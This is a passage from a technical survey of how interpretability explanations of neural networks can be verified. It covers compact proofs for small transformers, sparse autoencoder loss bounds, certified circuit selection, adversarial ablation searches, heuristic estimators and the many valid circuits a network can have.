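Apart from small effects of position, three tables of 64 by 64 numbers describe such a network completely. $S$ gives the attention score between the last token and each token in the input. $V$ gives the amount that attending to a token adds to each possible answer, and $D$ gives the amount that the last token adds directly. For an input $t_1, \dots, t_4$, the logit of answer $c$ is

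$$\ell_c = \frac{\sum_i e^{S(t_4,\,t_i)}\,V(t_i, c)}{\sum_i e^{S(t_4,\,t_i)}} + D(t_4, c)$$

The network attends to the largest number and copies it. The score $S$ rises by about 1.24 each time the attended number goes up by 1, almost regardless of the last token, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. On the input 20, 50, 31, 47, the head gives about 98% of its attention to the 50. For numbers above about 6, the largest entry in each row of $V$ is on the diagonal, so attending to 50 raises the answer 50 the most. The entries of $D$ are small.

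### Ruling out cases

The first big saving comes from the form of the equation. Let $m$ be the largest number in the input, and therefore the right answer. A wrong answer $c$ loses to $m$ exactly when

$$\sum_i g(t_i) < 0, \qquad g(t) = e^{S(t_4,\,t)}\bigl[V(t,c) - V(t,m) + D(t_4,c) - D(t_4,m)\bigr]$$

Suppose the input contains $m$, $p$, $r$ and the last token. The sum is the average of the sum with two copies of $p$ and the sum with two copies of $r$. If $c$ loses in both cases, it also loses with one copy of each. A proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers. The real networks also respond slightly to the order of the tokens, so the proof assumes the worst order.

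This leaves fewer than 180,000 combinations. The number of operations falls to $2^{25}$, about four million times fewer than brute force, and the average guaranteed accuracy is 95.3%. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It relies mostly on the network's architecture and hardly uses the fact that larger numbers get more attention.

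That fact becomes essential when a proof is limited to two numbers at a time. In one network examined closely, attending to the largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 logits over every other answer. A smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43 logits, but its effect depends on how much attention it gets. Relative to the largest number, a number just below it can contribute about 13 logits to a wrong answer, enough to overturn the lead. A number three below can contribute about 1.1 logits, and a number four below about 0.3.

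Once the gap is wide enough, it no longer matters which smaller numbers the input contains, and the proof can assume the worst ones. The proof counts inputs with too small a gap as errors. In this network, that step alone loses about 6.9% of the inputs.

A separate search finds how wide the gaps must be. The search doesn't add to the length of the proof, which only has to check the gaps, but a simple version of it takes longer than the brute-force proof. Finding a short proof may therefore take more computation than checking it.

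Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies in total, 100 of them cheaper than cubic. The table gives average results over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention table | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ | 67.5% |
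| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention and the direct path | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 28.3% |

The three sub-cubic proofs take about the same amount of computation at this size. The last one is more efficient only in that parts of its computation would grow more slowly as the network got larger. All of the proofs calculate the whole of $V$, because the researchers found no computationally efficient way to describe how the network copies.

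The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the input. With 20 numbers instead of four, a brute-force proof would take about $2^{148}$ operations. The cubic strategy took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average. It guaranteed 94.1% for five numbers and 91.4% for ten.

### Measuring how much an explanation leaves out

Unexplained dimensionality counts the numbers that a proof must take directly from the network because the explanation doesn't predict them. A brute-force proof needs the 64 logits for each of 16.8 million inputs, or $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof needs only 12,800 numbers, which make up $S$, $V$, $D$ and two small tables of position effects.

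Shorter proofs tend to have fewer unexplained dimensions, which Gross and colleagues take as evidence that compact proofs require understanding. The shorter proofs also give weaker bounds, even though they seem to reflect more understanding. Gross and colleagues attribute the weaker bounds to compression, since a shorter description of the network usually loses some detail.

The relationship reverses among proofs of the same kind. One group of strategies replaces the attention table with a simple approximation and uses singular values to bound the remainder. These strategies gave better bounds for networks whose real tables were closer to the approximation, and this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation between networks. So a more accurate explanation gave a better guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

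### Keeping the bounds useful

The approximation of the attention table is

$$S(q, t) \approx a(q)\,b(t)$$

where $a$ is almost constant and $b$ increases with $t$. This formula expresses the first half of the mechanism, that larger numbers get more attention whatever the last token is. A table of this form has rank one, meaning that it has only one nonzero singular value. In the trained networks, the leading singular value is about 620 times the next.

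The proof still has to bound the remainder. Attention depends only on differences between scores in the same row of $S$, so it is enough to limit how much the remainder can change those differences. If the remainder is a product of two matrices, $AB$, then for any row $r$ and columns $i$ and $j$,

$$(AB)_{ri} - (AB)_{rj} \le \sum_k |A_{rk}|\,\max_{i',j'}(B_{ki'} - B_{kj'})$$

A computer can evaluate the right-hand side without multiplying the matrices. Gross and colleagues call this the max row-diff trick. They also used it for the direct path, where the guarantee averaged 63.3%, compared with 0.0003% (about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs) using singular values alone.

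A second trick deals with quantities that share a variable. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$, but varying more than two variables at a time takes too much compute. Let $y$ be 0 or 1, with $f$ close to $10y$ and $g$ close to $-10y$. The sum is always close to zero, but adding the separate minima gives about $-10$, because it sets $y$ to 0 in $f$ and to 1 in $g$. The same kind of error occurs if a verifier allows a network and its circuit to receive different inputs.

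The "mean+diff" trick averages $f$ over $x$ and moves the average, $\bar f(y)$, into the other term:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f + g] \ge \min_{y,z}\,[\bar f(y) + g(y,z)] + \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y) - \bar f(y)]$$

In the example, both minima are now close to zero. The inequality always holds, but it helps only if $f$ depends weakly on $x$, and an explanation can show which dependencies are weak. Without this trick, the guarantee of the main sub-cubic proof drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

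### Small errors in every factor

The attention table is a product of four weight matrices. To avoid multiplying them, a proof can approximate each one separately and then bound how the four leftover parts combine. In the network that the researchers examined closely, these leftovers look like random noise, and their product changes the differences within a row by at most 1.85. This true error is about a quarter of the difference in score between neighbouring numbers, which is about 7 on the same scale (before the head divides all scores by $\sqrt{32}$).

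The bounds on this error depend heavily on how much of the product a proof calculates.

| Method | Bound on the error | Equivalent gap between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row-diff trick, after partly multiplying the matrices | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Product of the four matrices' largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Row-diff trick applied to each matrix in turn | 97 | 14 |
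| Product of the four matrices' overall sizes (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 | about 400 |

With a bound of 97, the proof can't rule out that a number gets as much attention as one 14 higher. It can succeed only when the largest number exceeds the others by more than 14, which happens in about a third of inputs, or when the input has no smaller numbers. The accuracy guarantee for this network is 29.3%, down from 63.5% with the tighter row-diff bound. The bound of 2,732 is vacuous, because even the scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440.

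Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. The bounds that take little compute allow for the leftovers in all four matrices lining up in the worst possible way, which they don't do in the real network. Multiplying the gains of a network's layers overestimates errors for the same reason, but here the problem appears inside a single attention head whose purpose the researchers understand.

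### Is there structure in the noise?

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. The leftovers may be accidents of training that happen not to reinforce one another, and the only way to confirm this may be to multiply them out. If so, better interpretability would not remove the obstacle. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour.

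The paper also supports a more hopeful reading, in which weak bounds reflect incomplete understanding and what looks like noise may contain undiscovered structure. To test this, the researchers replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random draws from the same distributions. In these random versions, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31 (standard deviation 0.13). The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftovers are not purely random. The errors are larger for larger numbers, perhaps because inputs with a large maximum tend to have a wider gap below it, where small errors matter less.

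However, the structure in this example makes the error larger. Explaining it would account for the difference between 1.31 and 1.85, but not for the difference between 1.85 and 97. Purely random matrices would still produce small errors, and the bounds that are quick to compute would still be loose, because they use only the sizes of the entries and ignore cancellation between them. A proof would need a quick way to check that a particular set of matrices cancels as random ones usually do. Multiplying the matrices is easy for a network this small, but the computation required grows with the size of the network.

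### Comparing a network with an idealised version

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and performing two in sequence has the same effect as performing a single one. Each network receives two rearrangements, $x$ and $y$, and must output their combination, $xy$. The researchers trained 100 of these networks, each with a single hidden layer of ReLU units.

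Their explanation represents the five objects as five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, so each rearrangement corresponds to a rotation or reflection that permutes the points. In the main version of the circuit, each hidden neuron responds to one pair of these points. If all the pairs are present with the right weights, the logit of an answer $z$ depends only on the combination $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. For the right answer, this combination leaves every object in place.

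This symmetry makes the proof short. In a network that follows the explanation exactly, the right answer has the same lead over its rivals for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so running the network once is enough to find the lead. Wu and colleagues use the explanation to build such an idealised network, $\tilde f$, from the weights of the real one, $f$. They then calculate an upper bound $\varepsilon(x,y)$ on how much of the lead the differences between the two networks can remove. If the idealised lead is $M$, then for every wrong answer $z$,

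$$f(xy) - f(z) \ge M - \varepsilon(x,y)$$

The real network is certain to be right whenever $\varepsilon(x,y)$ is smaller than the lead $M$. The accuracy bound is the share of input pairs that pass this test. The quantity $\varepsilon$ plays much the same role as the $\delta$ in a certificate for a circuit.

The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Their running time grows with the square of the number of rearrangements instead of the cube. All the networks were 100% accurate. The proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them but gave a bound of zero for about half, so the average guarantee was 50.4%.

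Many of the failures had a clear cause. Some networks were missing certain pairs of points. In others, weights that should have been the same for all pairs varied from pair to pair, and these networks also had larger weights and a worse training loss. The average guarantee was 91.7% among the 55 networks with neither fault. The researchers learned from the failed proofs that their explanation didn't fit every network, which supports the hopeful reading of weak bounds.

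They also tried to build a proof from an earlier explanation by Stander and co-authors, in which each neuron treats certain groups of rearrangements alike. The proof gave a bound of zero for every network. The idealised networks did favour the right answer, but the possible error was larger than the margin by which they favoured it. Wu and colleagues warn that this is only weak evidence against the earlier explanation. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves many choices, and some of theirs may have made the bound looser than necessary.

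### A layer that adds up areas

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP layers, which contain much of the computation in ordinary transformers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer with an MLP of 512 relu neurons. The transformer adds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that the network represents numbers as angles and that the MLP doubles these angles. They established the doubling by running the MLP on every input, but did not explain how the neurons produce it.

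The explanation is that the neurons approximate an integral. For a frequency $k$ and a possible answer $c$,

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{relu}\bigl[\cos\bigl(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\bigr)\bigr]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each neuron has its own angle $\phi_i$ and contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve. The next layer adds these areas. The weights fit this description closely. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied in most detail, the angle in each neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights, and the angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

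The proof of the error bound needs only the positions and widths of the rectangles. The curve's slope is at most 2, so at a distance $s$ from $\phi_i$ the curve differs from the top of the rectangle by at most $2s$. Adding up these differences gives a single bound that holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$. For $n$ evenly spaced rectangles the bound is $2\pi^2/n$, so doubling the number of neurons would halve it. A wider layer is therefore easier to certify under this explanation, as long as its angles stay evenly spread.

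For the network's four main frequencies, the bounds range from 48% to 70% of the integral's average size. The true errors, which the researchers found by checking every input, are only 3% to 5%. The bound assumes that all the rectangles err in the same direction, but some are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues say they don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

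They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output. These networks had 358 main frequencies between them, and the integral was accurate to within 10% for 295 of the frequencies. The median bound for these was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound.

The guarantee covers only the part of ReLU that depends on the absolute value of its input, and it does not bound accuracy. It also leaves out a weaker second frequency in each neuron. Without this frequency, the signal for the right answer nearly disappears for some pairs of numbers. The explanation behind the bound is therefore least complete on the inputs where the network is most likely to make a mistake.

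### Changing the network to fit the explanation

All these networks have a single layer of attention or ReLU units and perform a task with an exact mathematical definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, because a proof tests both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. But they say that scaling the method to much larger models is an open problem, since superposition adds more noise for a proof to bound.

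One response is to remove the noise instead of bounding it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretations. If further training shrank what the explanation leaves out, even a crude bound on the remainder might be small enough. In the attention head, for example, halving the leftover part of each of the four matrices would divide the bound of 97 by 16, to about 6, which is less than the difference between neighbouring numbers.

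The proof would then apply to the fine-tuned network. That would be enough for a developer who can release that network, but an auditor who has to assess the original would still need a bound on the difference between the two.

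## What can be guaranteed when no worst-case proof is within reach?

Neither verifiers nor compact proofs have given a usable worst-case bound on the output error of a circuit or dictionary in a large language model. Researchers can still get weaker results by bounding the average error, certifying the choice of a circuit instead of its output, searching for bad ablations without proving that none is worse, or estimating the error and accepting that the estimate may be wrong.

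### An average bound through a sparse autoencoder

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) bound a language model's average loss using measurements on a patched version of the model. To make the patched version, they replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction from its 64 strongest features and run the later layers unchanged.

The loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Averaging every prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary prevents this. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the loss then lies between about 1 bit and $\log_2 V + 1$ bits, so two models' losses cannot differ by more than $\Delta \approx \log_2 V$. For Llama-3-8B, $\Delta$ is about 17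 bits.

On any text, the original model's loss is at most the patched model's loss plus the absolute difference between the two. Let $\epsilon$ be the average of that difference, called the reconstruction gap. If $R$ denotes average loss over all texts from some source, then

$$R(\text{original}) \le R(\text{patched}) + \epsilon$$

The next term accounts for missing features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal run the SAE on a separate set of calibration texts and collect every feature that appears among the 64 strongest. They then bar the patched model from using any other feature. This changes nothing on a new text whose features are all in the collection. On other texts it changes the loss by at most $\Delta$. If such texts occur with probability $\eta$,

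$$R(\text{original}) \le R(\text{restricted}) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta$$

Nobody can measure these three quantities over all texts, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate them from $N$ random sequences of 32 tokens. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to be from the true average when every value lies in a known range. For 95% confidence in the whole bound, it adds a sampling error of

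$$\Delta\left(2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 60}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 120}{2N}}\right)$$

The table gives the terms for an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 test sequences.

| Term | Bits |
|---|---|
| Loss of the restricted patched model | 6.21 |
| Reconstruction gap | 0.92 |
| Missing features | 0.05 |
| Sampling error | 0.75 |
| Bound on the original model's loss | 7.92 |

(Because of rounding, the terms add up to slightly more than the total.)

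### What the bound adds to a direct test

Anyone who only wants to bound the original model's loss can test that model directly. Its measured loss is about 5.3 bits, and Hoeffding's inequality alone gives a bound of 5.5. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this direct bound is tighter. They use an indirect one because a direct test gives no information about the SAE, whereas their bound is small only if the SAE's reconstruction preserves most of the model's ability to predict text.

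The longer route counts the SAE's error twice, because the patched model's loss is already about 0.92 bits higher than the original's and the bound then adds the reconstruction gap of 0.92 bits. The gap alone is more informative. After adding its sampling error of 0.26 bits, we can say with more than 98% confidence that the reconstruction changes the loss by at most 1.18 bits on average. This bound is the closest the method comes to the $\delta$ in a certificate for a circuit.

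Even this figure can hide large errors. Within a 32-token sequence, better predictions on some tokens can offset worse ones on others, and mixing in the uniform guess reduces the most extreme errors. Measured token by token and without this mixing, the patched model's log-probability for the correct token differs from the original's by 1.4 bits on average. The two models' most likely tokens match 67% of the time.

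Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a bound non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from uniform guessing, which is $\log_2 V$. Their bounds were non-vacuous for all three models they tested.

| Model and layer | Test sequences | Direct bound | Bound through the SAE | Stricter version | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 2,000 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 3,008 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
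| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5,008 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

The stricter version bounds the sampling error for every set of features of the same size at once. The number of test sequences is the first at which this version beat uniform guessing. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal include it as a stress test and note that an ordinary certificate doesn't need it. The three set-ups use different SAEs and layers, so we can't tell from the table whether larger models are harder to certify.

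Beating uniform guessing is a weak test for a language model. Llama patched with the SAE at layer 20 passes it, even though its top choice matches the original model's on only 36% of tokens.

### Llama layer by layer

The choice of layer matters a lot in Llama. The third column of the next table gives what the bound would be with unlimited test text, and therefore no sampling error.

| Layer | Reconstruction gap (bits) | Bound without sampling error (bits) | Same top token |
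|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 9.86 | 25.24 | 0.0% |
| 12 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

Uniform guessing gives a loss of 16.97 bits, and the bounds at layers 4 to 16 would stay above that no matter how much test text was used, so they can't be useful. At layer 4, the patched model's own loss is 15.7 bits, barely better than guessing. The layer 16 bound is only 0.08 bits too high, and missing features account for 0.88 bits of it, so more calibration text might bring it below 16.97. At layer 30, increasing the calibration text from 0.28 million to 2.24 million tokens cut the rate of missing features from 25% to 0.3%.

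A useful bound is possible from layer 20 onward. The stricter version needed 450,000 test sequences at layer 20 and 10,000 at layer 30. The ordinary version would need about 300 at layer 20, by the formula above.

The results may understate what these SAEs can do. Their developers trained them to use 192 features at a time, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed only 64 so that all three models would have the same limit. At layer 30, the stricter bound beat uniform guessing after about 1,000 test sequences with 128 features, compared with 5,000 with 64 features and 774,000 with 16.

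The patched models' scores on standard tests follow a similar pattern. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a passage, the original Llama scores 63.4%. With the SAE at layer 4, it scores 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With the SAE at layer 30, it scores 58.2%.

Reconstructions of early layers could do more damage because they are less accurate or because their errors pass through more layers. To separate these causes, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the original and reconstructed activations through the same number of further layers. At each step they measured the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ more.

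Errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 were noticeable immediately, grew severely within one or two layers, and ended above 11 bits. Those from layers 12 to 20 started smaller but still built up over longer distances. Those from layers 24 to 30 started small and hardly grew. Distance to the output cannot be the only cause, because then all the errors would have looked alike after the first layer or two. Late reconstructions in Llama are therefore more accurate, and their errors are amplified less. In GPT-2 Small the bounds barely depend on the layer, so the pattern does not hold for every model and SAE.

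These bounds apply to text like the sample, which was English web pages. When the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones and measured again, the bounds for all three models were still better than uniform guessing, but none were when all the tokens were random.

### Certifying the choice of components

A circuit-finding algorithm starts from examples of a behaviour, such as photographs of crocodiles, and a slightly different set can produce a different circuit. Anani and colleagues certify that the choice of components is stable. Their method deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the runs show, with high confidence, that the algorithm selects it with probability above a threshold $\tau$. The method certifies a component as excluded if the algorithm leaves it out with probability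 above $\tau$. Otherwise, it abstains and leaves the component out of the circuit.

To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose that someone edits $r$ of the examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove every edited example, and the algorithm then receives the same data as it would have without the edits. So the edits can change the probability of selection by at most $1 - p^r$. A probability above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac12$, and solving for $r$ gives the number of edits that the certificate covers, called its radius:

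$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the radius is 1. Raising $p$ to 0.99 increases the radius to 59, but the algorithm then receives only 1% of the examples in a typical run.

The paper's theorem is slightly stronger than its proof supports. It states that a component's certified status stays the same after the edits, but the proof shows only that most runs would still favour the same decision. With a radius of 1, for example, a component's probability of selection could fall from 0.96 to 0.56. Most runs would still include it, but the method would now abstain and drop it from the circuit. The method gives no guarantee for components on which it originally abstained.

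The table compares certified circuits with those from a single run of the same algorithm, each at the size where it was most accurate. The photograph circuits are in ResNet-101, an image classifier, and the text circuits are in GPT-2 Small. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs selected because ordinary classifiers misclassify them.

| Task | Radius | Share kept, ordinary | Share kept, certified | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified |
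|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1 | 70% | 34% | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A | 1 | 40% | 34% | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| Recipient's name | 9 | 30% | 13% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Span of years | 50 | 4% | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Certified circuits are smaller on every task. In a circuit for digital watches, the neurons the method keeps respond to watch faces, while many of those it abstains on respond to hands and wrists. Averaging over many runs explains only part of the improvement. A simpler rule, which keeps every neuron that more than half of the runs select, gave less accurate circuits from the same 1,000 runs. The method can reuse each photograph's scores across runs, so one circuit took only 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for a single run.

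The circuits classify photographs accurately, but their answers can differ from the full network's. On ImageNet-A, the circuits are right on 94% of the photographs and the full network on only 7%, so their answers must differ on at least 87%. A verifier that checked output error would reject the circuits on most of these photographs. Each circuit is also tested only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles.

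The large radii for text also call for caution. Each text task has 100 example prompts, so deleting 99% of them leaves one prompt on average and none in about 37% of runs. At that deletion rate, a component can pass a 90% threshold only if the algorithm also selects it when no prompts remain. Larger sets of examples avoid the problem. With 1,000 photographs per class, about ten remain in a typical run even at a radius of 59, and the certified circuits were still more accurate than the ordinary ones.

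### Searching for the worst ablation

Random tests give a lower limit on the worst-case error, and a search that actively tries to cause errors usually gives a higher one.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies such a search to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction in the activations and writes to another. A second network predicts which subcomponents matter at each position in a text. On average it picks about 205 of the roughly 10,000 that the decomposition uses.

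If the remaining subcomponents are unimportant, removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged. This is a much stronger test than removing them all at once. Two subcomponents that cancel each other both count as important under this test.

To test the requirement, Bushnaq and colleagues multiplied each unimportant subcomponent by a number between 0 and 1. When they chose these numbers at random, the model's loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.84. They then had an adversary adjust the numbers in gradient steps to push the model's predictions as far as possible from the original ones. They had also used a version of this attack that needs less compute during training.

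| Steps of the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their decomposition as "somewhat robust" to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160 or more.

Every value in the table comes from an actual ablation, so each is a lower bound on the worst case for that batch of text, but not an upper bound. The divergence was still rising at 320 steps, and a longer or better search might find something worse. If the search had stopped at 20 steps, the result would have looked reassuring. A search is most useful alongside a proof. If a verifier proves that the error is at most 2 and a search finds an error of 1.5, the worst case lies between them, and tightening either bound would gain little.

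### Six subcomponents or 150

Adversarial testing can also change which circuit a researcher accepts. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction, and six were enough when they simply removed everything else. Four pass on to the next word the information that a princess is female, and the other two detect a verb that a pronoun might follow.

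This circuit passes the usual tests easily. It gives "her" a probability of 0.895 with all other subcomponents removed and 0.969 when they are partly present at random. But after four steps of adversarial search, the probability falls below 0.0005. The six subcomponents can produce the right word, but they don't suppress the parts of the model that raise the probability of other words.

Including the adversary in the search for a circuit raised the number of subcomponents needed for the princess sentence from six to 150. Even then, adversarial ablation lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443, so this larger circuit is also incomplete. For closing an angle bracket, the number rose from 14 to 158. Selecting against random ablations instead gave a circuit of 14 subcomponents for the princess sentence, which failed in the same way as the circuit of six.

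### How much robustness to ask for

Bushnaq and colleagues want robustness so that explanations of separate inputs can be combined. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one text and a second set explains its output on another. If the unimportant subcomponents are harmless in any combination, the two sets together still give the right output on both texts. Without this property, a decomposition could contain a special subcomponent for each training text, and so reproduce the model's output on all of them while revealing nothing about how the model works.

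However, they argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. A network in superposition contains many more circuits than it uses on any one input, and each unused circuit adds a little noise. Suppose that 1,000 unused circuits each add either 0.01 or $-0.01$ to a logit at random. The total typically has a magnitude of about 0.32. An adversary who removes only the negative contributions leaves about 500 positive ones, which add up to about 5. The unused circuits would then look important, although their combined effect in the real network is small.

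In the evaluation, the adversary has to choose one set of multipliers for a whole batch of 128 texts, so it can't exploit noise peculiar to one text and has to find faults that affect many. This makes the test more relevant to practical uses such as editing a model, where one change applies to every input. It also means that the worst ablation for a single text may give a worse result than those in the table.

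Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations someone might realistically perform and on which inputs. That is reasonable for an engineer who controls the ablations, but less reassuring to an auditor who worries about rare inputs, because a search that finds nothing may have missed them.

### Estimates that assume independence

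In the example with 1,000 unused circuits, a worst-case bound that ignores signs would be 10, while assuming that the signs are unrelated would give an estimate of 0.32. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center proposed making this kind of reasoning systematic.

A heuristic estimator would take a quantity and a set of arguments about its structure, and return a best guess of its value. When no argument connects two quantities, the estimator treats them as independent, so it takes the average of their product to be the product of their averages. A new argument can move the estimate up or down, unlike a proof, which later information can't overturn.

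Two discarded units, $10\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.9)$ and $-10\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.9)$, show how the guess would change. Suppose $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treating the units as unrelated gives an estimated root-mean-square error of about 0.25. Once we take into account that both units receive the same input, the estimate falls to zero, which is correct because they cancel. Adding the worst-case errors of the two units gives a bound of 2.

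Heuristic estimates could avoid the looseness that compounding structureless noise caused in the compact proofs. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftover parts of an attention head's matrices with random ones, they in effect made a simple heuristic estimate. It was far closer to the true error than the bounds that are quick to compute, but it was too low, which a valid upper bound cannot be.

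The danger is greatest for rare failures, where an estimate would also be most valuable. Suppose a harmful output requires ten conditions, each of which holds on one input in ten. If the conditions are independent, the failure occurs once in ten billion inputs, far too rarely for random tests to find. But if the same input feature triggers all ten, it occurs on one input in ten. An estimator that doesn't account for the shared trigger would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of a billion. Someone who chooses which arguments to give the estimator could also push the estimate in the direction they want.

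Including the shared trigger in the explanation would correct the estimator's error, but someone has to find the trigger first. Christiano, Neyman and Xu leave open whether a general estimator with the properties they want exists.

Neyman's *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never map two inputs to the same output. Consider a reversible circuit on $3n$ bits and the $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the outputs behaved randomly, about $2^n$ of them would also end in $n$ zeros, so a circuit for which none do would be an enormous coincidence. The conjecture is that some fast program can check a short explanation for every circuit with this property, while accepting no explanation for 99% of random circuits. Even if the conjecture is true, finding an explanation could take far more computation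 than checking it.

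## Does a small certified error show that the explanation is right?

Even a worst-case certificate with a tiny error guarantees only that a circuit and its network give nearly the same outputs on some set of inputs. It doesn't show that the network computes those outputs the way the circuit does, though people usually mean this too when they offer a circuit as an explanation. The whole network, taken as a circuit, explains nothing even though its error is exactly zero.

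### Different circuits with the same outputs

The toy network that Hadad and colleagues use to illustrate minimal circuits is a small example of this problem. It receives two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines six components with exclusive or ($\oplus$) to give $x_2$. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 output $x_2$ for every input, so a verifier would certify each of them with an error of zero. One of the 16 contains only the component that computes $x_2$. Another contains a component that computes $x_1$ and one that computes $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and combines them to get $x_2$. These two circuits share no components and describe different computations.

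Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute exclusive or. They tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, whose values fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total, most of which contradict one another.

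The number of interpretations grows quickly with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts, because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, but the decline levelled off at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be joined to the intact earlier layers to make a circuit for the whole network.

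A certified bound on the logit error would exclude some of these circuits, since Méloux and colleagues required only that a circuit give the right answer. But it couldn't distinguish between two interpretations of the same circuit, because the circuit's outputs, and therefore its error, are the same whichever gate a researcher assigns to a neuron.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. They draw a comparison to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants a smaller network could use any circuit that works. An auditor has more reason to care, because circuits that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on others. Preferring the simplest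 circuit, a natural tie-breaker, still left more than one circuit in these experiments.

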